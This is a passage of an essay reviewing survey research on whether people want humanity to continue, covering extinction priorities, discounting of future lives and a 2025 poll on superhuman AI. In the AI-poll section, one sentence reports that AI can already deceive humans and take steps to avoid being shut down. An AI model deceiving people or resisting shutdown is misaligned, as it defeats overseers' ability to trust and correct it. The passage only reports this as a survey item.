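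This result is hard to reconcile with the 63% who agreed that preventing extinction should come first. Both figures come from the same sample of 185 Americans, and both questions used the words "very highest priority". If 63% said that it should be the highest priority and 71% implied that it should not, at least 34% must have done both. Perhaps they used the first question to say that extinction matters a great deal. The ranking, which came from a different sample, is more consistent with the required likelihoods than with the 63%.

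People's estimates of the probability of extinction are unreliable too. The 2018 survey also found a median of 5% for the next 100 years, but it cites two samples of over 200 people in which Spencer Greenberg, using identical wording, got medians of 1% and 0.00001% for the next 50 years. Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. Of the 395 people in the 2018 survey, 49 volunteered that they rarely or never think about the subject, so their "5%" may mean little more than "unlikely".

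The required likelihoods look very high if one counts expected deaths, meaning the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose a man thinks that protecting a city of one million people should become the top priority once the chance of its destruction reaches 20%, which is 200,000 expected deaths. A threat to all eight billion people reaches the same number at a probability of 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. If his threshold for humanity is instead 30%, like the median American's, it is 12,000 times as high as his threshold for the city implies. Counting the loss of future generations would widen the gap.

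The calculation shows that the two thresholds are inconsistent, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. A 0.0025% chance over a century amounts to 2,000 expected deaths a year. Car crashes kill far more people than that in the United States alone, yet respondents ranked them last. So the city threshold may be the unreasonable one, at least for deciding what the whole world should do first.

Someone who counts only the deaths of people alive this century could consistently rank healthcare above preventing extinction, so the calculation doesn't show that respondents were wrong to do so. At the median American estimate of a 5% chance, extinction causes 400 million expected deaths over the century, or four million a year. Disease kills many times that number, and governments know more about how to prevent disease than how to prevent extinction. The ranking is much harder to justify for someone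 who cares strongly about everyone who might live afterwards, so it is some evidence that most respondents either don't give later generations that much weight or didn't think of them.

### Scope insensitivity

The failure to adjust from a city to the world is what psychologists call scope insensitivity, the tendency for people's concern, or the amount they would pay, to grow much more slowly than the number of lives at stake. Dickert, Vastfjall and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, trace it to people valuing lives based on their emotions, so that each further life adds less as the number of victims rises. *Compassion Fade* describes the same pattern in donations, citing a finding by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues that people value saving a life less when it is part of a larger tragedy. A donation that saves one woman seems less worthwhile if 87 other people are also in danger,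 although it does her just as much good.

Studies of smaller disasters give little sign that people would have a special dread of one that kills everybody at once. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results from studies where subjects chose between risks with the same expected number of deaths, such as 200 certain deaths and a small chance of far more. People who dislike large disasters as such should choose the certain deaths. Only 3 results point that way, while 13 point towards accepting the risk of the larger disaster and 3 are mixed.

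Most of these studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, far fewer than extinction would. Their results are also sensitive to wording. In the best known of them, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When they described the outcomes as deaths, 78% preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certainty of 400 deaths. When they described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% preferred the certainty of saving 200.

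Rheinberger and Treich also discuss an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that is closer to extinction. The government can remove a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, a 50% chance that 400 die, or the certainty that 200 die. Each option prevents 200 expected deaths. Sunstein thinks the government should prioritize the first risk, because losing two-thirds of the American population would be far worse than a million separate losses of 200 people, but worries that in practice it may come last.

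An individualist can interpret scope insensitivity in two ways. People's feelings may not fully reflect what they care about, in which case surveys underestimate the preference against extinction. Or people's preferences may not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, in which case it would be wrong to inflate those preferences on their behalf. One way to find out is to help people make the comparison and see whether they revise their priorities.

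### Two attempts to change people's priorities

In January 2023, Coleman and colleagues randomly assigned 1,000 Americans to two groups. One group first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people and said how likely it would have to be to become the highest priority. Both groups then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. This is a variant of unit asking, in which fundraisers ask donors what they would give to help one person before asking what they would give to help many. Five studies with 7,996 people in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) found that unit asking makes donors more sensitive to the number of people in need.

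It also partly worked here. The median required likelihood for human extinction was 20% without the city question and 9.5% with it, and the share of people whose required likelihood exceeded their own estimate fell from 75% to 63%. But the median answer was still far from proportional to the number of deaths. A 9.5% chance of eight billion deaths is 760 million expected deaths, 760 times as many as the certain destruction of the city would cause.

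Next, all participants compared reducing extinction risks with five other goals: healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. They rated each comparison from −3 (strongly prioritise the other goal) to +3 (strongly prioritise reducing extinction risks). The average was 0.54 among participants who weren't asked the city question and 0.64 among those who were, a difference that could be due to chance.

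In the second experiment, in March 2023, half of the 568 American participants took 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. One exercise described a volcano that probably won't erupt but is worth preparing for because it could kill thousands of people. In the trained group, 85% solved at least two of the three practice problems. The researchers then told the group to apply the method to the questions about extinction.

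The training barely affected the required likelihood, with a median of 20% against 22% in the control group, and it did not affect priorities (−0.69 against −0.68). But it lowered the median estimate of how likely extinction was from 12% to 5%. As a result, the share who found extinction too unlikely for preventing it to be the top priority rose from 61% to 77%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

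### Are the priorities fixed?

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be "relatively fixed". They add in the abstract of the accepted manuscript, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, that reason-based interventions hardly change these priorities. Alternatively, they suggest that people may not have known how to apply what they learned about volcanoes to extinction, or may already have been reasoning roughly this way without training.

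Independent evidence also suggests that people don't work out their priorities from probabilities. In the 2018 survey, people's estimates of the chance of extinction within 100 years had a correlation of only 0.18 with the priority they wanted its prevention to have, so differences in the estimates account for about 3% of the differences in priority. Similarly, Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023) note that the public ranks asteroid impacts near the bottom in likelihood but gives planetary defence a high priority. But if many people's estimates are little better than guesses, the correlation would be weak even if their real expectations mattered a lot. And asteroid defence may appeal to people because they can picture how it would work.

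The two experiments are weaker evidence for fixed priorities than they look. The city question moved only about 12% of respondents from thinking extinction too unlikely to thinking it likely enough. If each of them had rated extinction prevention one point higher on the seven-point scale, the group's average would have risen by 0.12. The actual difference was 0.10, with a margin of error of roughly 0.18. So the experiment rules out a large change among these respondents but not a moderate one.

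The training may have had two effects that cancelled out. It taught people to take large stakes seriously, which should raise the priority they give to preventing extinction, but it also cut their estimate of the probability of extinction by more than half, which should lower it. The unchanged average could therefore mean either that people ignored the lesson or that they applied all of it.

The control groups are the biggest problem for the "relatively fixed" reading. Neither group got the city question or the training, and both rated preventing extinction against the same five goals on what looks like the same scale. Both were made up of Americans from the same survey site, questioned two months apart. Yet one group rated preventing extinction above the other goals, averaging +0.54, while the other rated it below them, averaging −0.68. The gap of 1.22 points is about twelve times the effect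 of the city question and far too large to be chance. Answers to the funding question that Schubert and colleagues asked in 2019 would average about +1.4 on this scale.

The article does not explain the gap, but the order of the questions differed. In January, respondents estimated the probability of extinction only after they had compared preventing it with the other goals. In March, they gave the estimate first. Respondents in the 2024 survey also gave the estimate first, and they also ranked preventing extinction below four of the five goals. Typing a figure such as 5% may remind people how unlikely they think extinction is, and they may then rank its prevention lower. If so, their priorities depend on perceived likelihood after all. The January respondents had also just pictured a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it came about, which may have made extinction seem more urgent.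 Someone may instead have scored one of the scales backwards, since the two averages are close to mirror images, though nothing in the article indicates such an error. An experiment that varied only the order of the questions would help to decide between these explanations.

Unless the gap is a scoring error, people's priorities seem to change little when they are taught about probability but shift easily with the context of the survey. For an individualist who follows Harsanyi, this is nearly the worst combination, because informed preferences should respond to the teaching and stay stable across surveys. The weak response to the two interventions would be a sign of conviction only if people also gave the same answer from one survey to the next.

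### What people would pay

How much people would pay to make extinction less likely is a better measure of the strength of their preference than a ranking, but few studies have measured it. ORI's *The End of the World* is a research project on public views of extinction that the US National Science Foundation is funding from 2025 to 2028. Its investigators describe the existing literature as "scanty".

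The nearest substitute is *Willingness to pay for health gains*, a study of what people in six European countries would pay for an international system that gives early warning of disease outbreaks. The first survey, in 2018, included about 500 people in each country, according to *Did the COVID-19 pandemic change the willingness to pay*, which describes the method. Respondents chose an amount from a scale and then stated the most they would pay. At least 92% were willing to pay something in every scenario. In the catastrophic scenario, where the system cuts the risk of immediate death from 60% to 20%, they offered an average of €24 a month, only about 39% more than in the basic scenario.

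These amounts are hard to take literally. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the respondents took the 60% risk to be their own, a reduction of 40 percentage points would be worth $4 million by the same calculation. Nobody expects them to have that much money, but €24 a month is so much less that they were probably naming a reasonable price for a public service. Answers about extinction would presumably have the same problem.

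Economists have instead calculated what people should be willing to pay. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified even if future generations count for nothing. In the model of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent planner would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Both calculations rest on assumed values, so they don't show what the public would agree to pay.

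Jones's argument does help an individualist in one way, because it relies only on people's wish to stay alive. That is a preference about their own lives, so it counts even under Parfit's Success Theory and Dworkin's rule. The argument gives a strong reason to prevent an extinction that kills people, but no reason to prevent one that happens gently after everyone now alive has died. A survey that found people willing to pay large sums to prevent extinction would not show that they want humanity to continue, because they may only want to stay alive themselves. Researchers would have to ask about an extinction that doesn't threaten the respondent's own survival.

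*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, an undated conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, comes close to this. The researchers asked people to compare a humanity of one billion people at a time that lasts 300 years with a humanity of one million at a time that lasts 300,000 years. The total number of people and their happiness are the same in both. People preferred the smaller, longer-lasting humanity, which suggests that they value its continuation beyond the happy lives it contains. However, some may have doubted that a world of a billion people would be as pleasant as a nearly empty one, whatever the researchers told them to assume, and choosing between two imaginary futures required no sacrifice. The researchers hypothesize that people find more meaning in their lives when they know humanity will last a long time. This is close to Scheffler's conjecture,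 and if it is right, the preference is partly about the respondents' own lives.

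## Surveys and allocation experiments on future generations

People who say they care about future generations may mean that they want any future people to fare well, or that they want humanity to continue. A woman who votes for deeper storage of nuclear waste may want to make sure that it poisons nobody in the year 3000, a wish that an empty planet would satisfy as well as a healthy population would. Extinction would frustrate the desire for humanity to continue, even if nobody suffered.

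Most people who have one of these wishes presumably have the other too, but the two can conflict. Someone who expects life in the year 3000 to be miserable may hope, for the sake of the people who would live then, that nobody will. Surveys seldom separate the two wishes, because the researchers who run them are mostly interested in climate policy or public health, where everyone assumes there will be people to benefit. So an individualist who wants to know how many preferences extinction would frustrate can't simply use the surveys' percentages.

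### Agreement in 34 countries

The surveys with the most respondents are four rounds of the Eurobarometer, a series of opinion polls for the European Commission. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) pooled the answers that 109,513 people in 34 countries gave between October 2009 and May 2011. Interviewers asked whether they agreed that "we need to reform to benefit future generations", even if that meant "making some sacrifices now". More than half agreed in every country except Latvia (48%). Agreement was below 60% in Lithuania and above 70% in all the other countries, with many above 80% or even 90%.

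The statement is easy to agree with because it doesn't specify how large the sacrifices would be or who would make them, and respondents had no opposing statement to weigh it against. In the years after the financial crisis, respondents may also have associated "reform" with pensions and public debt more than with the distant future. Latvia had just been through one of Europe's deepest recessions, so many Latvians may have been tired of sacrifices.

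Agreement was almost unrelated to people's political ideology (a correlation of 0.03) or age (0.07). The researchers had decided in advance to treat any correlation below 0.10 as meaningless in such a large sample. They had no measure of income for Europe, but respondents had placed themselves on a ten-step ladder from the lowest to the highest level in society. People on higher steps were slightly more likely to agree (0.13), which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in answers. In four American samples (3,558 people in total), the correlation with income was only 0.04. Conservatives felt somewhat less responsible for future generations (−0.21), though the political divide was about twice as large for responsibility to reduce climate change (−0.45).

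A preference that people hold regardless of their politics should be less likely to disappear when political fashions change. But correlations with ideology and age would also be weak for any statement that nearly everybody accepts, because there is little disagreement to predict.

Syropoulos and colleagues analyse two other Eurobarometers, from 1988 and 2008, in which the share of people who expressed concern for future generations ranged from 25% to 79%. Both surveys were about protecting the environment. In one, interviewers noted whether people mentioned future generations, and in the other they gave people a checklist of reasons for dealing with climate change.

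Both formats probably lowered the figures. Someone who doesn't mention future generations may still think they matter but have thought of her own health first. On a checklist, future generations compete with other reasons, and a person who doubts that the climate is changing may not tick any. The formats could easily explain much of the gap between these results and the 70% to 90% who agreed with the statement about reform. But the surveys also differed in subject, year and countries covered, and nobody randomly assigned the formats, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap they caused.

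The higher figures measure what people accept when someone suggests it, whereas the lower figures count unprompted mentions and so measure what people already have in mind. An individualist who counts only preferences that people would act on without a reminder has some reason to prefer the lower figures.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed and relies on self-reports. In one of the American samples (395 people), those who felt more responsible for future generations reported saving energy and doing other environmentally friendly things more often (a standardised coefficient of 0.48, which can be read like a correlation). They reported giving hardly any more to charity (0.08), a difference that could be due to chance, though it became statistically significant after adjusting for age, income and similar traits.

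Support also drops when people consider a specific policy. *How much do we value future generations* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2020) surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China in 2019. Most said they cared about future generations, and many would have accepted a somewhat lower standard of living to improve people's lives in the future. Yet many did not support the two policies in the survey. Someone who cares about the people of 2100 may still oppose a tax meant to help them if she expects her government to waste the money.

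### How many generations ahead

The Eurobarometer statement doesn't say which future generations it means, and most people probably thought of their children and grandchildren. Law and Syropoulos tried to find out how far concern extends, as they describe in the Miami Herald's *Americans care more about future generations than many think* (2026). They showed American adults a list of the present generation and the next 50, counting 25 years for each, and asked how many belonged within their "moral circle". The average answer was about 28 generations, or 700 years. The averages were lower, at 16 and 17, when they asked how many generations society and government should consider in their decisions.

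The year 2500 is about 19 generations away, so on average these respondents thought that people alive then deserve moral concern but that governments need not plan for them. The averages may hide much disagreement, because the mean would also be 28 if half of the respondents ticked all 50 generations and the other half ticked six. The length of the list may also have affected the answers. A respondent with no settled view might have stopped near the middle, which on a list of ten generations would have been 125 years away.

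A separate group guessed what the average American would answer. They put the limit of moral concern at 21 generations, seven fewer than the actual figure, and the policy horizon at 13. This is slight evidence against the suspicion that people exaggerate their concern to look good, since this group did not believe that everybody else was so concerned. But the same gap would appear if people think they care more than average.

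Psychologists built the Longtermism Beliefs Scale from philosophers' writings about longtermism, the view that concern for people in the distant future should strongly influence what we do now. Respondents rate each of the scale's seven statements four times, for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now, using sliders from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

Researchers then classify someone as a "longtermist" if her score for 1,000 years is above 75 and her scores for the three later dates are no lower. In *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024), 185 of 771 Americans (24%) met both conditions. Their average score over the whole scale was 93, compared with 49 for everyone else.

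The rule can exclude people who express far more concern for every period than someone it counts as a longtermist. A person who scores 76 for all four dates qualifies, but one who scores 98 for the next thousand years and 97 for the next million does not. The second condition is meant to pick out people who don't discount distant generations at all, so it excludes anyone whose concern fades even slightly. The 24% is therefore not an estimate of how many people care strongly about the distant future.

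The scale also measures whether people believe they can influence the future, not only their concern for it. Syropoulos and colleagues describe longtermists as people who think that future people have moral rights and that we can influence their lives. Someone may be convinced that people a million years from now have rights and still doubt that anything she does could affect them. That doubt would lower her score for the later dates and place her among the non-longtermists.

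Longtermists also cared more about their own legacy, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.9 for the others. If part of their concern for the future is a wish to leave something people will remember, that part is about their own lives and is easier to count under the more restrictive individualist views. It would also imply a wish for humanity to continue, since a legacy needs somebody to receive it.

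### Dividing resources between today and 2500

In *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024) asked 1,615 adults in Sweden to divide a fixed amount of imaginary resources among people living today and in the years 2100, 2300 and 2500. Giving more to one group left less for the others, a trade-off people don't face when they agree with a statement about the future. Before dividing the resources, participants said how many children they had or planned to have, and read an estimate of how many descendants they would have over the next 250 years.

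On average, participants gave the largest share to the present generation, and each later date got less than the one before. Of the several curves the researchers compared, one with a particularly steep initial drop fitted best. It gives resources for the present generation a weight of α and those for a generation at distance t a weight of β/(1 + γt). If β is smaller than α, every future generation immediately gets less weight, and γ determines how quickly the remaining weight shrinks with distance. The curve fitted only slightly better than one that declines by a constant percentage, and it left more than half of the variation in the answers unexplained, so participants must have differed widely.

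Agneman and colleagues treat a more even division as a sign of greater altruism. That is plausible, but people could also divide unevenly for other reasons. A participant who expects the people of 2500 to be much richer might give them little because they will need little, and one who fears that humanity will be extinct by then might regard anything given to them as wasted. The 250-year projection of descendants may also not have helped much with the later dates, because it ends before 2300.

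The researchers also asked about four policies that would reduce carbon emissions by raising the prices of flights, food, fuel and clothing. They calculated what each policy would cost participants based on their existing spending on these things. People who had given more to distant generations supported all four policies more strongly, even after adjustment for age, income, education, gender and place of residence. So how people divided imaginary resources has some connection with what they would pay, although the payments were hypothetical too.

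Half of the participants were randomly assigned to do the descendants and allocation exercise before reading about the policies, and the other half did it afterwards. Doing it first raised average support for the policies by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, or 15% of a standard deviation. The increase was statistically significant for every policy except the one on flights. It was clear among women and nonbinary participants but not among men, though the difference between these groups was too uncertain to rely on.

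This experiment shows that thinking about later generations for a few minutes makes people slightly more willing to support costly policies. Everybody both learned about their descendants and divided the resources, so the experiment can't show which of these had the effect, or whether the estimate of their descendants made participants more generous towards the future. The researchers didn't ask again later, so the effect may have faded within a day. For an individualist, the small shift is mildly reassuring, because a preference that a short exercise could overturn would hardly be worth taking into account.

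The task assumes that there will be people in 2500, so participants couldn't say whether there should be. A participant could allocate generously to people in 2500 and still think it wouldn't matter if humanity died out peacefully in 2400.

### Lives now against lives later

Economists have studied the same trade-off with lives instead of resources. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. In a typical question, the government can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes against pollution, one that saves 100 people now and one that saves 200 people 25 years from now. A second question made the rejected programme more attractive, for example by having it save more people. From these choices, the researchers estimated that the median respondent would find saving about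 44 lives in 100 years as good as saving one life today.

This answer implies a yearly discount rate, the rate at which the value of saving a life shrinks as it moves further into the future. If that rate is a constant δ, a life saved in T years is worth e^(−δT) times as much as a life saved now. If saving N people in T years is exactly as good as saving one today, then N × e^(−δT) = 1, so δ = ln(N)/T. With N = 44 and T = 100, the rate is ln(44)/100, or about 3.8% a year. The same calculation for the other delays gives quite different rates.

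| Delay | Future lives equal to one life today (median) | Implied yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

If people discounted lives at a constant 16.8% a year, one life today would be worth about 20 million lives in a century, not 44. Most of the decline in the value placed on future lives happens early, much as in the Swedish allocations. The comparison is rough because different groups answered for different delays. The rates for lives were close to those for money. Over five years, the median respondent discounted a lottery prize at 20% a year.

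Respondents were sharply divided, which the median does not show. With a delay of 100 years, 47% preferred a programme that saved 100 people now to one that would save 7,000 later. About 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer people.

Respondents' own explanations suggest that many of those who always chose the present may still care about people a century from now. In the Washington survey, 31% of this group said that technology would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future is uncertain. Neither reason implies that later lives matter less. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which comes closer to indifference. Cropper and colleagues accept that people who mentioned technology may not have been answering the intended question.

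These beliefs can greatly change the implied discount rate. Suppose a respondent says that saving 44 lives in 100 years is equal to saving one life today. If she is certain that people will still need the programme then, her discount rate is ln(44)/100, or 3.8% a year. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance that they will, she expects the programme to save 8.8 of the 44 lives, and her rate is ln(8.8)/100, or 2.2%. If she puts the chance at one in 44, she expects it to save one life, and her rate is zero.

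Much earlier research concluded that people care far less about the welfare of future generations than about that of present ones. In the last chapter of his dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, the behavioural economist Shane Frederick examined how far this result depends on the question asked. He surveyed 401 people using many versions of the question, and the implied preference varied greatly between versions. Some led people to think of considerations such as uncertainty, while others obscured them. Many versions revealed no preference for present over future generations.

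A survey could simply ask whether it is worse if one person dies of pollution next year or if one person dies of it in a hundred years. This question involves no programme that could fail and no chance that a cure will arrive first, so a respondent who thinks all lives are equal can say so. In the formula, having no preference between generations means that N = 1, and since ln(1) is 0, the implied rate is 0% instead of 3.8%. A million deaths a century from now count for about as much as 23,000 deaths today at 3.8%, and as much as a million deaths today at 0%.

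Uncertainty may not fully explain why people value future lives less. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, asked 5,095 Americans in six studies to compare saving one life today for certain with a less certain chance of saving more lives in a later generation. People valued lives less as the uncertainty grew, and also as the generations became more distant. Participants may still have had doubts about distant generations that the stated probabilities did not cover, but the result makes it less likely that everyone would treat all generations alike if the question were clear enough.

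Cropper and colleagues examined whether the discounting was selfish. Forty per cent of the national sample said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but these people were no more likely to choose the present. Older respondents discounted more, as one would expect if they were partly thinking of themselves. Parents of children under 18 also discounted more when the delay was 25 years or longer, perhaps because they wanted to protect their children while the children were young.

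None of these rates measures how much people want humanity to continue. Both programmes leave the number of generations unchanged, so a respondent who prefers to save 100 people now can assume that humanity will survive either way. Someone could consistently discount future lives at 5% a year and still be horrified by the prospect of human extinction. The studies are more useful as a warning about measurement, because a reasonable change of format can shift the result from apparent indifference to future people to equal concern for present and future people.

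### Whether a happy new life counts for anything

People may want humanity to continue because they think it is good that happy people come into existence. Philosophers often attribute to common sense a different view, which Jeff McMahan named the Asymmetry in 1981. On this view, if a child would have a miserable life, that is a reason not to create it, but if it would have a happy life, that is no reason, or only a weak one, to create it. The strict version makes it hard to object to a peaceful extinction on behalf of future people, because their happiness would be no reason for humanity to continue and the misery of some would be a reason for it to stop.

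Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, tested how many people hold this view. He told American volunteers about a happy couple with two children who were deciding whether to have another. Respondents judged whether various facts counted morally for or against having the child, or were irrelevant. One fact was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that it would have an especially bad one, not worth living. He mixed these with other facts, such as that the child would be good at sports. He excluded the 10% of respondents whose answers made no sense to him, such as that a good life counts against having the child.

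Nearly three-quarters of the rest said that a good life counts in favour and a bad life counts against. The Asymmetry was not statistically significantly more common than the view that neither fact matters. When Spears had a new group rate the strength of each reason on a nine-point scale, 78% gave the good life at least some weight.

People who had just judged the bad life were somewhat more likely to count the good one, presumably because they noticed the parallel. This effect appeared mainly among those who did poorly on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In another experiment, each respondent considered only one child, whose quality of life Spears had picked at random from 0 to 10. The better the life, the more people counted it in favour of having the child, and this connection was stronger among respondents who had taken the reflection test first. So people seem more inclined to count happy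 lives when they think harder, which an individualist who follows Harsanyi would see as a point in favour of counting them.

Respondents might have been thinking of the joy that a happy child brings to its parents. Spears ran another experiment in which some people read that the parents, their other children and everyone else would be just as well off either way. This made no difference to the answers.

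Still, Spears asked about a couple's moral reasons, not about whether a new happy person makes the world better. People can believe that an additional happy person would improve the world but deny that this gives any couple a reason to have a child, especially if they dislike others telling women how many children to have. Women were less likely than men to count the happy life as a reason, and Spears suggests that men may underestimate the costs of bearing and raising children. So the answers may understate how many people think happy lives add value to the world.

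Among the 183 Americans in the 2019 survey, those who agreed that a new happy person makes the world better judged extinction only slightly worse than the others did. If one new happy life has value, the billions that extinction would prevent should have a great deal of value, but many people who accept the premise apparently don't draw that conclusion.

### From concern about future people to wanting them

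Concern for how future people fare is still some evidence of wanting future people to exist, because both often come from the same attachments. A man who worries about what a hotter climate will do to his great-grandchildren usually wants to have great-grandchildren. This reasoning works best for the next few generations. When he thinks about the year 3000, he has no particular people in mind, and a duty not to harm whoever is alive then does not imply that anyone should be alive.

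The Eurobarometer results therefore don't show exactly how many people want humanity to continue, but they make it hard to claim that most people are indifferent to what happens after their death. The allocations and life-saving choices suggest that any such wish is weaker for people further in the future, though part of the apparent weakening may only reflect doubts about what anyone can do for people so far away in time.

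The Longtermism Beliefs Scale and Spears's questions come closer to measuring how many people want humanity to continue. The 24% who count as longtermists probably include many who want humanity to last for thousands of years, since a central idea of longtermism is that extinction would destroy humanity's vast potential. Three-quarters of Spears's respondents accept a weaker claim, which commits them to wanting humanity to continue only if its future is good. If they came to expect that most future lives would be miserable, their answers would give them a reason to want humanity not to continue. Describing a utopian future had a large effect in the 2019 experiments, which fits a preference with this condition. An individualist who counts this preference should also include the condition.

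## The 2025 Future of Life Institute survey on superhuman AI

The surveys on future generations don't cover who will make decisions in the year 2500. Someone who wants humanity to last may or may not object to a future in which many people live contentedly under AI systems that nobody can overrule. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults about AI that matches or surpasses human experts. To the institute's knowledge, this was the first large public survey of American attitudes to developing such systems.

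The Institute is not a neutral sponsor, since in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its summary of the survey, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), concludes that the public has given policymakers "a clear mandate". So it is worth checking what respondents read before they answered and whether pollsters with no such campaign get similar results.

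### The sample and the definitions

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed people online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reached them by text message and through an online panel, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm selected all respondents at random. But people usually volunteer for online panels, so choosing panel members at random does not produce a random sample of the public. The stated margin of error, 2.2 percentage points, also seems to leave out the extra uncertainty from weighting. If weighting mattered as much here as in the Annenberg survey described below, the margin would be about 2.8 points, which is still small compared with the main results.

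Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and do a wide range of tasks as well as skilled human experts. The examples included running a scientific project from start to finish and managing a company's strategy. Respondents later read about "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that only outperformed most people would not meet this definition.

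Both descriptions mentioned that supporters expect benefits and critics warn of risks, but the one for superhuman AI was less balanced in other ways. Its examples included planning that can "outmaneuver human organizations", and it said that many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks, without mentioning researchers who doubt this. On the other hand, the descriptions gave respondents at least some idea of what they were judging. In a poll that asks only about "AI", one person may be thinking of a chatbot and another of military robots.

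### Never, or not until it is safe

In the survey's best-known result, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. This figure combines the 30% who said nobody should ever develop it and the roughly 34% who would accept it once it has been proven safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, 17% said nobody should ever develop it and 40% wanted proof of safety and controllability first.

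The 34% chose an answer that required both safety and controllability. People who value human control for its own sake and people who value it only as a means to other ends could both choose this answer, so the result doesn't show how many of each there were.

The motives of the 30% are less clear. They rejected even a system that is proven safe and controllable, so they may have objections unrelated to safety or control, or they may doubt that anyone could produce such a proof. Worry about jobs probably doesn't explain why so many more people rejected superhuman AI outright than expert-level AI, because a system that matches human experts would already threaten most skilled jobs. Being surpassed seems to matter to these people, either because they think a more capable system is harder to control or because they don't want humans to come second.

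The Future of Life Institute also reports that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". Those people answered that companies should develop the technology as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette counts 16% as supporting the development of superhuman AI under current conditions, which means that roughly another 11% would leave it to normal business processes, arguably a better description of the status quo. Support is low on either count, but the second figure is about three times the first.

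Respondents could support as many approaches to advanced AI as they liked. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% in favour and 12% against, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals had about as much support, and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. The third most popular approach, with at least as much support as the pause, was regulation like that of software, which in practice faces far lighter rules than medicine. More than a third of respondents must therefore have backed regulating AI both like a drug and like software, so these figures may not reflect strong demands.

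Some people evidently support nearly anything that sounds reasonable. Among respondents who knew least about what AI can do, 39% supported unrestricted development in this part of the survey, but only 23% picked one of the two permissive answers when they had to choose a single position on superhuman AI. The single choice is therefore better evidence of what people want than the 73% or the support for a pause.

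An individualist who follows Harsanyi would be interested in what well-informed respondents said. Of those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. But the test's correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down. Knowing this is a reason to be cautious, so the test partly selects for cautious people. People who work in AI and machine learning lean the other way, with 52% supporting unrestricted development, but they have jobs and investments that could influence their answers. Neither group's answers are a good guide to what the public would think if it had all the relevant facts.

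### Polls by organisations that don't campaign for a pause

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in AI, asked Americans to choose between safety and speed in AI development. The think tank, if anything, has reason to hope for answers in favour of speed. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this means developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if this means fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

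This question is better than most because both options have a drawback. Seventy-nine percent of the same respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many must have chosen the rules even though they wanted the United States to lead. The choice is also lopsided when the question names a rival. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, about eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

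The broad phrase "safety and data security" weakens the Gallup question. Someone whose bank details were stolen could choose the rules without thinking about who controls AI. Others may have been thinking of foreign enemies. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that, in polling by the same two organisations, nearly nine in ten Americans said foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the country within 20 years. The cautious option is also to "maintain" rules, which makes it sound like no change.

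The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) chose "too little". So did 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country.

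The Center questioned 1,241 of the same people again in the summer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between people's answers in the two surveys about AI's impact on the country. That is fairly stable for a vague question about the next ten years, though many people must have changed their answer by at least one step in the four months between surveys.

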